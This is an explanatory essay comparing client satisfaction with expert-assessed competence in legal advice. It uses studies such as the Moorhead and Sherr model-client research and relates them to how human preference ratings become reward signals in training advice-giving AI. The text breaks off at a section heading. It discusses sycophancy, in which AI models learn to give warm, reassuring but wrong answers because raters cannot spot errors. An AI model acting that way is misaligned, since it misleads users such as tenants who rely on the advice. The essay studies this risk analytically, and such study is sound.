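# Client satisfaction, legal competence and the reward signals used to train advice-giving AI

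## What clients can judge, and how ratings become a training signal

Client satisfaction is a client's own rating of an adviser or the advice, and it can be high when the advice is wrong. Suppose a tenant takes a landlord's court papers to an advice office. The adviser listens for half an hour, explains the papers in plain words and says that nothing needs doing before the hearing. The tenant goes home reassured and would recommend the office. But the papers required a written reply within two weeks, and missing that deadline weakens the tenant's good defence. This example is fictional, but when researchers sent trained people to pose as clients of real advisers, some left satisfied with bad advice.

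Language models now answer questions like the tenant's, and their developers train them partly on users' ratings. Whether that is a problem depends on what the ratings measure. Legal work is a good place to check, because researchers have been trying since at least the 1970s to measure its quality in ways other than asking the client.

### Quality and outcome

*Quality in legal services* (Sullivan, 2011) is a research review written for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. It separates three dimensions of quality. Technical competence is whether the advice is legally correct, complete and suited to the client's situation. Service competence, or service quality, covers the client's experience of the adviser's accessibility, listening, clarity, speed and courtesy. (Interpersonal manner, which doctors call bedside manner, is the part of service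 quality that consists of warmth, attention and tone.) Utility of advice is whether it helps the client make a decision and move forward.

Utility overlaps with technical competence, since advice that ignores the client's circumstances is also poor legal work, but the two are worth assessing separately. A letter that correctly tells a tenant how to sue a landlord who has no money is legally sound but doesn't help the tenant. For evidence on utility, Sullivan drew on a 2006 study by Pleasence of people with legal problems. After adjustment for the type and seriousness of the problem, about 70% of those who obtained advice had it resolved, against about 60% of those who handled it alone and 40% of those who did nothing. Getting advice therefore probably helps, though people who seek it may also be more persistent. The figures don't measure whether any particular adviser was good.

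The outcome, meaning what happened to the client's case or problem, is distinct from all of these because it doesn't depend only on the quality of the lawyer's work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of summary judgment briefs, which argue over whether a court should decide a case without a trial. A strong brief may fail because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one may succeed because the law plainly favours that side. Lawyers' win rates therefore partly measure the strength of their clients' cases.

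Outcomes can be partly corrected for the strength of the case. *Evaluating the Competence of Lawyers* (Rosenthal, 1976) describes Rosenthal's earlier study, based on interviews with 60 Manhattan residents who had each recovered at least $2,000 for a personal injury. He wrote a fact sheet on every claim, listing the injury, the medical costs, the lost income and the strength of the case on liability. Five people experienced in negligence claims, some from the plaintiffs' side and some from the insurers', then valued each claim without knowing what the client had received. In 44 of 57 cases (77%), the client had received less than the panel's average. This method controls for the strength of the case as far as a fact sheet can record it, but not for a client's wish to settle quickly, and a panel that valued claims too high would have produced the same figure. Rosenthal thought that outcomes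 might be a usable measure for injury claims and criminal defence but not for most other work, since a lawyer in a commercial negotiation should not be judged by whether the merger went through.

Clients tend to judge quality partly by outcome. In the research that Sullivan reviewed, 92% of people who had won at a court or tribunal regarded the process as fair, compared with 18% of those who had lost. Users of legal services were also more satisfied with the outcome of house purchases (92%) than of accident and injury claims (69%), where there is an opponent. Outcomes may also influence experts' judgments. In a 2001 pilot study, solicitors reviewing other advisers' files were more likely to rate a file below competence if the client had gained nothing financially. Weaker work may have won less, or knowing the result may have influenced the reviewers.

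### Legal advice as a credence good

Economists had already distinguished qualities a buyer can check before a purchase, like the colour of a coat, from those the buyer discovers only through use, like the taste of tinned fish. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot evaluate in normal use without extra, costly information. Its example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ is diseased, and the patient is in no position to know whether it is. A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after receiving it.

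Almost fifty years after Darby and Karni made this argument, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates its two premises. The seller can assess what the customer needs but the customer cannot, and it is cheaper for one firm to diagnose the problem and do the work than to split them between firms. So the mechanic who says the gearbox must be replaced also charges for the new one, and a customer who doubts the diagnosis has to pay for a second. Darby and Karni concluded that sellers in a competitive market will persistently tend to prescribe more than the customer needs. Chiu and Karni cite, among other evidence, a study from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. This fits the theory, although doctors' families may differ from other families in health as well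 as in knowledge.

Legal advice is a standard example of a credence good, but the tenant's problem differs from the one in Darby and Karni's 1973 paper. The adviser was honest but mistaken and gave too little help, whereas Darby and Karni worried about too much. The tenant also has less evidence to judge by. A motorist can usually tell afterwards whether the car runs, even if the gearbox didn't need replacing. *The Economics of Credence Goods* uses a wider definition that fits law better, in which consumers may be unable, even afterwards, to observe which quality they received. A litigant can attend every hearing and watch everything the lawyer does, and still lack the legal knowledge to say whether another argument would have worked better.

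Several features of the market make learning harder still. The Competition and Markets Authority (2016), in its *Legal services market study*, called technical quality "largely unobservable to consumers". Clients also rarely buy legal services. In the Authority's survey of individual consumers in England and Wales, only 14% had faced a legal matter and used a provider for it in the previous two years, and 32% of those describing an experience were using a provider for the first time. Clients seldom see what another provider would have advised. Some 22% had compared providers, but comparing two firms' prices and websites does not show how their advice on the same problem would differ. Many clients also need a provider to tell them what their legal problem is, as well as how to resolve it. In another survey cited in the *Legal services market study*, about a third of people with a legal problem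 had no understanding of their legal position when it began.

An error may also never be discovered. The Authority's criteria for a good will include accurate drafting, valid signing and witnessing, and ease of probate (the process of settling the estate). A fault in any of these may surface only after the client has died.

Even so, about 72% of the respondents told the Authority that they could adequately judge the likely quality of a provider's help. Longer interviews showed that they relied on "gut feel", a sense of trust and how the provider had dealt with them. According to Sullivan, consumers tend to assume that every lawyer knows enough law, and to find the idea of poor legal advice unfamiliar. If they believe that competence does not vary, they have good reason to choose a lawyer based on service.

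Clients can still catch some mistakes. In a 2011 survey of 1,275 people unhappy with a legal service, 38% complained of errors by the lawyer, such as a misspelt name on a will. A larger business that regularly uses lawyers can learn which of them to trust, and trade unions and estate agents see many more transactions than any one member or customer does. The credence problem therefore varies in degree, and is worst for a first-time client with an error that takes legal knowledge to find. A person who asks a language model about an eviction can easily be in that position. Asking a second model costs almost nothing, which removes one of Darby and Karni's obstacles, but the user can then choose between the two answers only by how they read.

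### From preferences to a reward signal

Developers train language models on people's reactions through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. First they collect preference data, which records which of two responses to the same question a person preferred, or how people rated a single response. Then they fit a reward model, which takes a question and a response and returns a number predicting how highly people would rate the response. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that get higher numbers.

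The step from choices to numbers usually rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to language models. *RENEW* (2026) and *CDRRM* (2026), two papers on learning from preferences, both set it out. Write rA and rB for the reward model's scores of responses A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to that choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons.

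Rearranged, the formula converts votes into scores: rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 75 out of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, about 1.1. Only the gap has meaning, because adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A high reward means that people would tend to pick this response over others, and it gives no separate information about whether the response is true.

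Suppose, as a crude simplification, that a response's score r is a × (competence) + b × (manner), where a and b are the weights implied by raters' choices. Response A is warm and wrong, with competence 0 and manner 1. Response B is curt and right, with competence 1 and manner 0. The gap rA − rB is then b − a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, raters prefer the wrong answer 62% of the time. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, they prefer it 27% of the time. If raters cannot see the error at all, a is close to zero, and collecting more comparisons will only make the estimate of their preferences more exact, not raise a.

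OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step. The company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them "according to the reward signals", and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. A reward signal is a score that training pushes a model to increase, and a company can use several together. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. It says the relative weighting of these signals shapes the model's behaviour, but it does not publish the weights. Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback among the training material for its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, and also does not say how much it counts.

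Lay preference is therefore one signal among several, and its share has probably shrunk. Early methods relied mainly on human comparisons, according to *RubricHub* (2026). Developers then added rewards for answers that a computer can check, such as a program that passes its tests or a sum with a known result. Little legal advice can be checked this way. For open-ended questions, many researchers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. Another AI model marks each response against the criteria, and a program combines the marks into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this extends training beyond checkable subjects but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the model doing the marking. The signals can also differ by subject. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training separate specialist models, each with prompts and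 reward signals for its own domain.

Rubrics can still depend on human preference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used them to train models in medicine and science. It found that criteria written for each question worked better than one generic list, and that rubrics written with the help of reference answers were more accurate. It measured accuracy partly by how often a rubric gave the higher score to the response people had preferred. If the people whose preferences are used in such a check cannot recognise a legal error, a rubric can agree with them perfectly and still miss the error. Preferences can also come from experts. Yang and colleagues collected 1,530 pairwise judgments on legal tasks from practising attorneys, and the Bradley–Terry formula would treat those judgments exactly as it treats a tenant's.

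Raters also see different things from clients. A rater who compares two responses may notice that they contradict each other, and so learn that at least one is wrong. The tenant in the advice office had only one piece of advice and no means of suspecting an error. A user who presses a thumbs-up button under a single answer is in the same position. But a client sometimes finds out how the problem ended, while a rater working on somebody else's problem never does.

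Two claims need separate evidence. The first is that client ratings of lawyers follow interpersonal manner more closely than technical competence. Testing this requires a measure of competence that does not come from the client, such as peer review, in which experienced practitioners assess the work against set criteria. The second is that AI preference data do the same, or in the terms used above, that b is larger than a. The first claim could be true and the second false if seeing two answers together lets lay readers notice mistakes that a client with one answer would miss.

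## What surveys, reviews and interviews say clients value in lawyers

Clients want lawyers who know the law. In *How People Use Legal Services*, Pleasence and Balmer (2026) surveyed 2,063 people in Australia, outside the state of Victoria, who had recently used a legal service. Of these, 51% said the provider's skills and experience had guided their choice, while 49% mentioned the method of communication and 48% the location. In research that Sullivan reviewed, most clients named relevant knowledge as the most important quality in an adviser. So if client ratings follow interpersonal manner more closely than technical competence, this may be because clients have little evidence about competence, and is probably not because they are indifferent to it.

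### Satisfied and dissatisfied clients

Most clients are satisfied. The Legal Services Consumer Panel, which represents users of legal services in England and Wales, commissions a yearly survey. The 2026 survey covered 3,802 people who had used a legal service in the previous two years. According to Legal Futures' *Most consumers think they should keep interest from client accounts* (2026), 90% were satisfied with the service and 91% with the outcome. In 2012, 79% were satisfied with the service. In Australia, Pleasence and Balmer found that 91% were satisfied overall, and most of those gave the top rating.

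Even when satisfaction is this high, many clients can have received poor work. Suppose ten of 100 such clients were dissatisfied, and experts who examined all 100 files judged 20 substandard. At least ten of the substandard files would belong to satisfied clients. The 20 is hypothetical, and the real number could be 2 or 40, because neither survey paired clients' answers with an expert's assessment. The rise in satisfaction since 2012 is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more competent or quicker to return calls, or the mix of cases may have changed. The mix matters because satisfaction varies by service. In 2026 it was highest among users of will-writing and power of attorney services and lowest among criminal clients. The Legal Services Consumer Panel's *Work Programme 2026 27* (2026) includes a plan to caution against reading too much into rising satisfaction.

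Satisfaction does depend heavily on whether clients feel they got what they came for. Of the Australians who got everything they needed, asked for and had been told to expect, 98% were satisfied. Of those who got none of it, 69% were dissatisfied, 6% were unsure and about a quarter were still satisfied. But the clients themselves reported whether they had got what they needed, so the tenant in the advice office would probably have been among the 98%.

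People's reasons for dissatisfaction are more informative. In the 2011 survey of 1,275 unhappy clients that Sullivan reviewed, 43% cited delay and only 15% poor advice. In an earlier survey of 1,553 adults in England and Wales, 55% of dissatisfied users blamed the time taken and 12% the advice. Dissatisfied Australians most often said the provider had not done enough (38%), and 31% complained that nobody had told them about progress.

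Clients notice mistakes as well as service. Perceived mistakes came second in the Australian list, at 33%, and were also a common complaint in the 2011 survey. But a client who spots a misspelt name may miss a wrong opinion about a limitation period. Low figures for poor advice could therefore mean that bad advice is rare or that clients rarely recognise it. A survey of dissatisfied people cannot show which, because a client who never discovers an error has no reason to be in the sample.

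Official complaints are an even weaker guide. Only 28% of the dissatisfied Australians raised their concerns directly with the provider. In the 2026 survey for the Consumer Panel, 40% of dissatisfied clients did nothing, up from 28% a year earlier.

When researchers ask open-ended questions, clients talk mostly about a lawyer's manner. Sullivan cites a 1999 study by Sommerlad and Wall in which a small group of legal aid clients said what they valued in an adviser. They mentioned interpersonal qualities 121 times and technical or legal ones 45 times. The lawyers in the study also mentioned personal factors more often, but by a smaller margin, 97 to 70.

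These counts measure what comes to mind, which is not the same as what matters. Clients appear to take legal knowledge for granted, much as airline passengers who talk about delays and legroom assume the pilot can land. People in the research Sullivan reviewed assumed that all lawyers are competent, thought of the law as fairly black and white, and expected quality to vary less among lawyers than among builders or restaurants.

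### What reviewers write on Avvo

Online reviews avoid one weakness of surveys, because nobody has chosen the questions. *Think Like a Client* (Cornett, 2019) analysed reviews from Avvo, a US website where people look up and rate lawyers. Cornett works at IAALS, a legal research centre at the University of Denver. Avvo supplied all 669,255 reviews posted between May 2007 and March 2017, of which 253,870 were at least ten characters long and written by registered users. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,232 from these, with at least 40 from each of 20 areas of law. They replaced any review that came from someone other than the client or gave no reason for its verdict. Two people then labelled each passage using a list of 124 topics, such as "promptly respond" or "quality of legal advice".

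The results fall under five headings: communication, demeanour, the business side (cost, value and outcome), legal work and tenacity. Every topic that Cornett discusses appeared in at least 5% of the sampled reviews, and some appeared in more than a quarter. But Cornett chose not to publish a count for any topic, reasoning that how often clients mention something does not show how much it matters to them. Clients wrote about both manner and legal skill, and the study therefore does not support the claim that they care more about manner.

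Reviewers were more specific about communication than about legal knowledge or the quality of advice. Their comments on communication often described something that happened. One said a lawyer on holiday rang back within a couple of hours on New Year's Day, and another said their lawyer usually answered emails in under 15 minutes. Comments on legal knowledge and the quality of advice were mostly general. Legal knowledge often appeared in a list of virtues, as when one client called a lawyer "cheerful, kind, [and] knowledgeable". Reviewers had evidence that their lawyer was responsive, but many seem to have had only an impression that the lawyer knew the law.

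Some clients did have evidence of their lawyer's competence. One complained that a lawyer had "sued the wrong party". Another had changed lawyers and reported that the new one did in three weeks what the old one had failed to do in six months. That client could compare two lawyers' work on the same case, a little like a rater comparing two AI responses.

Avvo reviewers are self-selected and very positive, with an average rating of 4.67 out of 5 across the whole collection. Cornett argues that this does not matter for the study, which aimed to learn what makes clients satisfied rather than how satisfied they are. That is reasonable for the study's aim, but the skew matters a lot for whether ratings track competence, because a client whose will contains an undiscovered error can leave the same five-star review as a client whose will is sound.

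### Respect, trust and winning

According to psychologists who study procedural justice, how clients are treated matters so much because people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. *Evaluating Lawyer Service Quality in Chapter 7 Bankruptcies* (Palmer, Andaleeb and Joyner, 2005) traces the idea to Thibaut and Walker (1975), who distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning how far people take part in the procedure and influence it. Thibaut and Walker found that control over the process was the key to satisfaction with legal procedures.

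Tyler later named four things people use to judge whether proceedings are fair: voice (a chance to take part), respect (treatment with dignity), trustworthiness (whether the person in authority cares about their needs and means to treat them fairly) and neutrality (whether that person is impartial and honest). In a 1990 study of injury lawsuits, Lind and colleagues found that a sense of dignity was crucial to how fair litigants thought the procedure was. The same seems to hold when much more is at stake. Tata, Goriely and colleagues (2004) report in *Does mode of delivery make a difference to criminal case outcomes* that Casper, Tyler and Fisher found that people convicted of serious crimes in three US cities did not judge their treatment by the sentence alone.

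The outcome still has a large effect, since winners in the English research described earlier were far more likely than losers to think the process fair. But procedural justice research finds that respect and voice have a separate effect. They can make a loss easier to accept, and their absence can make a win less satisfying.

These studies mostly asked about courts and judges. Palmer and colleagues applied the theory to lawyers. They wrote to all 530 people who had obtained a bankruptcy discharge through small law firms in one Pennsylvania court district over five months in 1997, asking them to rate their lawyer's trustworthiness, interpersonal respect and competence. In a regression predicting satisfaction from the three ratings, the coefficients were 0.68 for respect, 0.52 for trustworthiness and 0.36 for competence. With the other two ratings held constant, a client one standard deviation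 higher on respect was about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on satisfaction. Together the three ratings accounted for about 85% of the variation in satisfaction.

Manner counts for nearly twice as much as competence in these coefficients, but Palmer and colleagues measured perceived competence. The coefficients therefore don't estimate the weights a and b that determined the reward in the earlier example, where a was the weight on real competence. Clients rated competence by saying whether the lawyer knew a lot about bankruptcy law and specialised in it, which most of them were in no position to check. They rated respect by saying whether the lawyer was friendly, polite and sociable, which anyone can judge. Everybody in the study had obtained the discharge they wanted, so it cannot show how respect compares with winning. Only 89 people replied, or 17%. Low response is common in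 this field (28% of clients answered a postal survey in an English legal aid pilot), and those who reply may differ from those who don't.

Even when a survey asks about competence separately, clients' answers may partly reflect their satisfaction with other qualities. Hill (1993), in *The attorney/client relationship*, a master's thesis at the University of Montana, used questionnaires from 126 clients and found that those more satisfied with their lawyer's communication were also more satisfied with the lawyer's legal competence. Hill concluded that satisfaction with communication directly affects satisfaction with competence. That may be true, but correlations from a single questionnaire could also arise because lawyers who communicate well are better lawyers, or because pleased clients rate everything highly.

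### Praise after a failed claim

Clients can still trust their lawyer after their case fails. Melville, Stephen and colleagues (2012), in *He did everything he possibly could for me…*, interviewed 30 people who had brought medical negligence claims through one specialist firm in northern England, and read the firm's files on them. Sixteen had settled and 14 had withdrawn after advice from their solicitor. Most of those who withdrew still believed they had a good claim, but very few blamed the solicitor. Almost all blamed the independent medical expert whose report had ended the claim, who they felt had not listened or had sided with a fellow doctor. Some blamed the legal system or their own lack of money to continue.

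The researchers used the files to compare what clients believed with what had happened. Many clients took the quantity of correspondence as a sign of hard work, and one recalled a pile of papers at least four feet high. Much of the solicitors' work was obtaining medical records, sending reminders when they were late (in 19 of the 30 cases) and reporting progress. Several clients remembered their solicitor saying that they clearly had a good case, although, judging by the files, nobody had promised them success. In one case a solicitor asked an expert a question that probably had no bearing on the claim, because the answer was important for the client's "peace of mind".

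Melville and colleagues conclude that solicitors are highly successful at deflecting dissatisfaction onto other people in the system, and that they do this to protect their reputation and keep getting recommendations. The interviews are good evidence that clients blamed people other than their solicitors, but weaker evidence that the solicitors caused this. The expert's report did decide whether a claim could continue, and solicitors passed unfavourable reports on to clients, so a client who blamed the report was right about what stopped the case.

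Such a client could not tell whether the solicitor had chosen a suitable expert or should have paid for a second opinion, and the researchers did not assess this either. The firm also decided which clients to contact and was reluctant to include some of the disgruntled ones, so the sample leans towards people who liked their solicitor. The study shows how clients can remain satisfied after a bad result, but it cannot be used to estimate how often satisfied clients have received bad work.

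### Public and private defenders in Edinburgh

Researchers in Edinburgh recorded how comparable cases ended, which the other studies did not. In October 1998 the Scottish Legal Aid Board opened an office of salaried solicitors to defend people accused of crimes, alongside private solicitors whom it paid case by case. The law that created the office required an independent evaluation, which Tata, Goriely and several others carried out. Their evaluation, *The Public Defence Solicitors' Office*, covered only summary cases, the less serious ones that courts try without a jury. They drew about 2,600 cases from court records and separately surveyed and interviewed clients.

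The design was nearly a randomised experiment. The Board "directed" accused people born in January or February to the public office by withdrawing their normal right to legal aid through a private solicitor. But private solicitors resented this and got around it by obtaining waivers or working unpaid, and 60% of the directed clients who had a lawyer used a private one for all or part of the case. The researchers therefore had to adjust statistically for differences between cases. After direction ended in 2000, they also surveyed a small group who had chosen the public office for themselves.

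| | Private solicitor | Public office, chosen | Public office, directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the firm again | 83% | 60% | 46% |
| Solicitor did "a very good job" of listening | 74% | 65% | 53% |

The court results partly matched these ratings. After adjustment, a public defender's client had about an 88% chance of being convicted of at least one charge, compared with 83% for a private solicitor's client. The two groups went to prison at about the same rate (15–16%) and for similar periods (85–87 days on average).

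The public office's clients tended to plead guilty earlier. Some of them would have been acquitted had they waited, because prosecutors often dropped cases late. Prosecutors abandoned 16% of the private cases that reached the day of trial. Fees probably influenced the timing of pleas. One public defender said that a private solicitor might earn £500 by entering a not guilty plea and negotiating later, but perhaps £25 by settling the matter at once.

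The lawyers clients preferred had slightly fewer clients convicted and no better record on sentencing. This doesn't show that clients recognised a better defence. Tata and colleagues report that clients readily said they could not judge the technical side, and instead judged solicitors on whether they listened, believed them, explained things and stood up for them. The gap between directed clients and volunteers also suggests that part of the low rating came from resentment at having no choice. A higher conviction rate isn't clearly a sign of worse work either, because pleading early spares a client months of worry and sometimes time in custody. Tata and colleagues regard the choice between pleading early and holding out as highly debatable.

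The ratings and the verdicts may have had a common cause. About 71% of private clients strongly agreed that their solicitor had really stood up for their rights, compared with 48% of those who had chosen the public office. Tata and colleagues found no evidence that public defenders explicitly pressured clients to plead guilty. If the defenders influenced pleas, they did so by giving less support to clients who wanted to plead not guilty. Clients could experience this weaker support as a businesslike manner, and it could also lead to their conviction. If so, a rating of the solicitor's manner carried some information about the defence itself. However, the evidence is only a difference between group averages. The researchers do not report whether the clients who gave low ratings were the ones whose cases went badly.

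### Communication as part of competence

The Edinburgh results suggest a wider objection to treating manner and competence as separate. Clients cannot use advice they don't understand, and a lawyer who doesn't listen may miss the fact that decides the case. Sommerlad and Wall's research, which Tata and colleagues also cite, suggested that solicitors who failed to establish rapport would not learn enough from their clients to do technically competent work.

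Some communication failures are themselves legal errors. Hill cites a 1986 American Bar Association profile of malpractice suits against lawyers, which classed 16% as arising from dealings with the client. Just over half of those involved failing to inform the client or obtain the client's consent. For the negligence claimants in northern England, much of the solicitor's work was chasing records and reporting progress, so those who judged the solicitor by the letters were judging a large part of the job.

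Clients can tell better than any outside expert whether an explanation was understandable, and advice that nobody can follow is poor advice, so there is good reason not to dismiss their ratings as mere reactions to charm. But this objection doesn't cover the tenant's case, where the advice was wrong and the tenant followed it because it was so easy to understand. Nothing in the conversation would have given the tenant a reason to rate the adviser lower, because finding the mistake would have required checking the advice against the court's rules.

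## What happened when experts checked the advice

Finding the tenant's mistake requires a record of what the adviser said and someone who knows the law well enough to check it. For *An Anatomy of Access*, Moorhead and Sherr (2002) had both. They trained people to pose as clients with scripted problems and sent these "model clients" to legal aid providers in England and Wales. The model clients wrote down the advice and rated each visit, and experienced practitioners then assessed some of the advice.

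### Ninety-five interviews

The Legal Services Commission, which ran legal aid, wanted to know how often providers sent people to a specialist when a problem lay outside their own field. The researchers worked with practising lawyers to design three problems, about debt, housing and a child's special educational needs. They chose solicitors' firms and not-for-profit advice agencies that specialised in other fields, and arranged 294 enquiries, 175 in person and 119 by telephone.

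More than half of the providers the clients reached said immediately that they couldn't help, and nearly all of those suggested somebody who might. Some providers never answered the phone, and others offered an appointment too late for the research timetable. Only 95 visits led to an interview, which lasted 14 minutes on average.

Immediately afterwards, each model client wrote an account of the advice, answered a checklist of questions about specific legal points and rated the encounter. About 54% found the adviser's manner very helpful and another 35% found it fairly helpful. Clients particularly liked advisers who showed concern for their predicament. About 74% felt they had received clear advice on how to proceed.

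In 50 of the interviews, the adviser gave advice without suggesting that the client go anywhere else. Moorhead and Sherr sent the reports of these interviews to their reviewers, since a client with no other lead is most likely to rely on the advice. The reviewers rated the advice inadequate in 26 cases and poor in nine, 70% in total. They judged 20 of the action plans (40%) damaging to the client's interests. In two-thirds of the cases, they thought the adviser should probably have sent the client elsewhere.

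The reviewers weren't especially harsh. They tended to pass an adviser who said little of substance but invited the client to come back, as long as none of the advice was misleading. They also distinguished weak advice from harmful advice. One debt adviser's help lacked detail and was partly wrong, but a reviewer thought it "so cursory it's unlikely to have prejudiced the client".

### A mother with three months' unpaid rent

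The housing problem was similar to that of the tenant in the advice office. A single parent with a young child was three months into a six-month tenancy. She had applied for housing benefit, the state's help with rent, on the day she moved in, but the council still hadn't decided her claim and the landlord had received no rent. Two days before the visit, he had phoned to say he wanted her out, perhaps by the weekend.

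A full answer had several parts. The landlord could not evict her without a court order, and if he tried, she could turn to the police, the council or the courts. She should not leave voluntarily, because the council might then treat her as having made herself homeless. The council had a legal time limit for deciding benefit claims, and a client who could quote it had a better chance of getting the money and so keeping the flat. Most seriously, under the law at the time, a landlord who had served the correct notice on a tenant more than two months in arrears could obtain a mandatory order for possession, which the judge had to grant whatever the reason for the arrears.

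Of the 34 model clients who received advice on this problem, 33 learned that the landlord needed a court order. Sixteen heard what to do if he tried to evict them without one. Only nine said the adviser had definitely explained how to get the benefit claim decided, and four said the adviser had warned them about leaving voluntarily.

Moorhead and Sherr describe three of these visits in detail. The first adviser offered to represent the client in court, where she could explain herself and "the judge would be sympathetic". The second said judges had some discretion and might be able to defer the eviction, given the benefit delay and the child, but told the client she should have chased the claim earlier. The third said the court would not grant possession at all, because the delay was due to housing benefit. All three were wrong about the judge's powers. The reviewer thought the first client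 might underestimate her problem and see no need for further advice, and the third would probably do nothing despite a serious threat of eviction.

These errors would have been hard for a client to catch. Each adviser was right that the landlord needed a court order, so a client who checked that part would have found it correct. The wrong part would have sounded fair, because most people would expect a judge to care that the council had caused the arrears. Moorhead and Sherr also found that much of the inaccurate law elsewhere in the study seemed to come from the adviser's impression of what would be just, and that it tended to play down how serious the client's situation was.

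The published account shows how a reassuring answer can be wrong, but it doesn't include the ratings from these three visits. Evidence of how clients felt about bad advice therefore has to come from the study's totals.

### What the totals prove

Moorhead and Sherr wrote that most of their model clients felt they had received adequate advice when they had not. They did not publish a table matching each client's rating to the review of the same visit, but their totals show that this kind of mismatch occurred in at least ten cases. Of the 95 clients, 25 did not feel that they had received clear advice, and the reviewers found 35 cases of inadequate or poor advice. Even if all 25 clients were among those 35 cases, the other ten felt that they had received clear advice.

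Ten is probably too low, because it assumes that every client who felt unclear had received advice that the reviewers marked down. That would be odd, since some of the other interviews produced no advice at all. If feeling clear were unrelated to the quality of the advice, about 26 of the 35 would have felt clear.

The same subtraction gives no minimum for damaging advice. There were 20 damaging plans and 25 clients who felt unclear, so every client with a damaging plan could have been among those 25.

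Ratings of the adviser's manner are more informative because so few were negative. Only 11 of the 95 clients called the adviser not very helpful or not at all helpful, so at least 24 of the 35 badly advised clients must have found the adviser very or fairly helpful. The same is true of at least nine of the 20 clients with damaging plans. "Fairly helpful" could be faint praise, however. One client who chose it wrote that the adviser seemed to listen with concern but never grasped the problem. It is possible that no badly advised client chose "very helpful", since 44 clients did not give that rating.

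Clients were more sceptical when asked whether the adviser had dealt with the whole problem. Of the 51 who received advice and no suggestion of anywhere else to go, 22 thought the adviser had dealt with the problem and 29 thought the adviser had dealt with only some of it. The reviewers assessed 50 of these cases and found the advice adequate or better in 15. So at least six clients thought the adviser had dealt with the problem when the advice was inadequate or poor. But most of the 51 knew that something remained undone, although three-quarters of all those interviewed felt clear about how to proceed. How much a rating reveals about competence may depend a good deal on which question the client answers.

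These figures can't show how often people receive bad legal advice, because the researchers chose advisers working outside their specialism and the damaging plans came from about 7% of the visits they arranged. The numbers are also small. The model clients had no home to lose, which may have made them calmer and less grateful for reassurance than real clients. They had also worked through a checklist of legal points, which may have alerted them to gaps an ordinary client would miss. The reviewers saw only what the client had written down, so a point the client forgot could count against the adviser.

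### Which mistakes the clients noticed

In the education problem, the model client was the mother of a seven-year-old who might be dyslexic. She wanted to know how to get a formal statement of her daughter's needs. A good adviser would have told her that she could ask the local education authority for an assessment without going through the school, that time limits applied, and that she could appeal to a tribunal if the authority refused.

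One adviser's only advice to the mother was to talk to the school. The client called her "very pleasant" but complained that the adviser had "singularly failed to address the issue". The reviewer called the advice hopeless and dangerous. The adviser's pleasant manner did not mislead this client, because she had asked three times where she stood and noticed that she got no answer. Another adviser typed words into a computer, said he couldn't find anything suitable and told the client to confront the head teacher. The client and the reviewer were both critical.

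On two other visits, the client and the reviewer disagreed. One client wrote that the agency had treated her "with respect, empathy and professionalism". The reviewer found that the adviser knew some law but had given the wrong advice, and thought this might be more damaging than ignorance, because a client who has met an adviser who seems knowledgeable will probably not go elsewhere. On the other visit, a different adviser read out information about the assessment process from a file. The client found it confusing and disjointed, but the reviewer was broadly satisfied, despite a muddle over time limits.

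The visits show a plausible pattern, though there are too few to establish a rule. The clients noticed when an adviser left their question unanswered, and they disliked advice they couldn't follow, but one of them missed a wrong answer from someone who seemed to know the subject. The earlier formula for a rater's choices gave competence a single weight, a. These cases suggest that the weight varies with the kind of mistake. It may be quite large for an obvious omission and close to zero for an error stated fluently.

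### Real clients on film

Real clients, rather than people acting as clients, have also rated advice that an expert then assessed. In *The Value of Experience in Legal Competence*, Sherr studied 143 filmed first interviews between clients and their solicitors or trainee solicitors, mostly about family matters or criminal charges. Each client filled in a form straight after the interview. A legally qualified and experienced trainer in legal interviewing assessed the recordings from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), with 4 as average.

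On their own seven-point scale, clients gave the advice and plan of action an average of 6.6, and 72% gave it the maximum. Only one client (0.7%) scored it below the midpoint. The assessor rated the quality of the advice below average, meaning fairly bad or worse, in 32% of the interviews. Sherr does not report a correlation between the two sets of scores, but since only one client gave a score below the midpoint, nearly everyone whose lawyer gave advice that the assessor considered fairly bad or worse must have rated it at the midpoint or higher.

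A second person sat in on 36 interviews. These companions were no more critical of the advice, and 30 of them also gave it the maximum rating.

Sherr's results cast doubt on the idea that clients are good judges of manner. The assessor rated the lawyer's empathy below average in 51% of the interviews. About 38% of the lawyers did not greet the client, and 83% did not introduce themselves properly. Yet clients rated the way the lawyer spoke to them 6.7 on average, slightly higher than they rated the advice. The ratings may differ partly because an interviewing trainer looks for techniques whose absence a client might not notice. Sherr also suggests that clients feel relieved after a first interview because they have told their problems to a professional who listens, and the lawyer has not yet had to keep any promises. If so, ratings given at that point do not closely reflect either competence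 or manner.

Clients and the assessor broadly agreed when Sherr compared trainees with qualified solicitors. Clients' satisfaction with the advice was 6.7 for both groups. The assessor scored its quality at 4.4 for trainees and 4.5 for solicitors, a difference well within chance. The clients' scores were so close to the maximum, though, that they left little room for a difference to show.

### The contracting pilot

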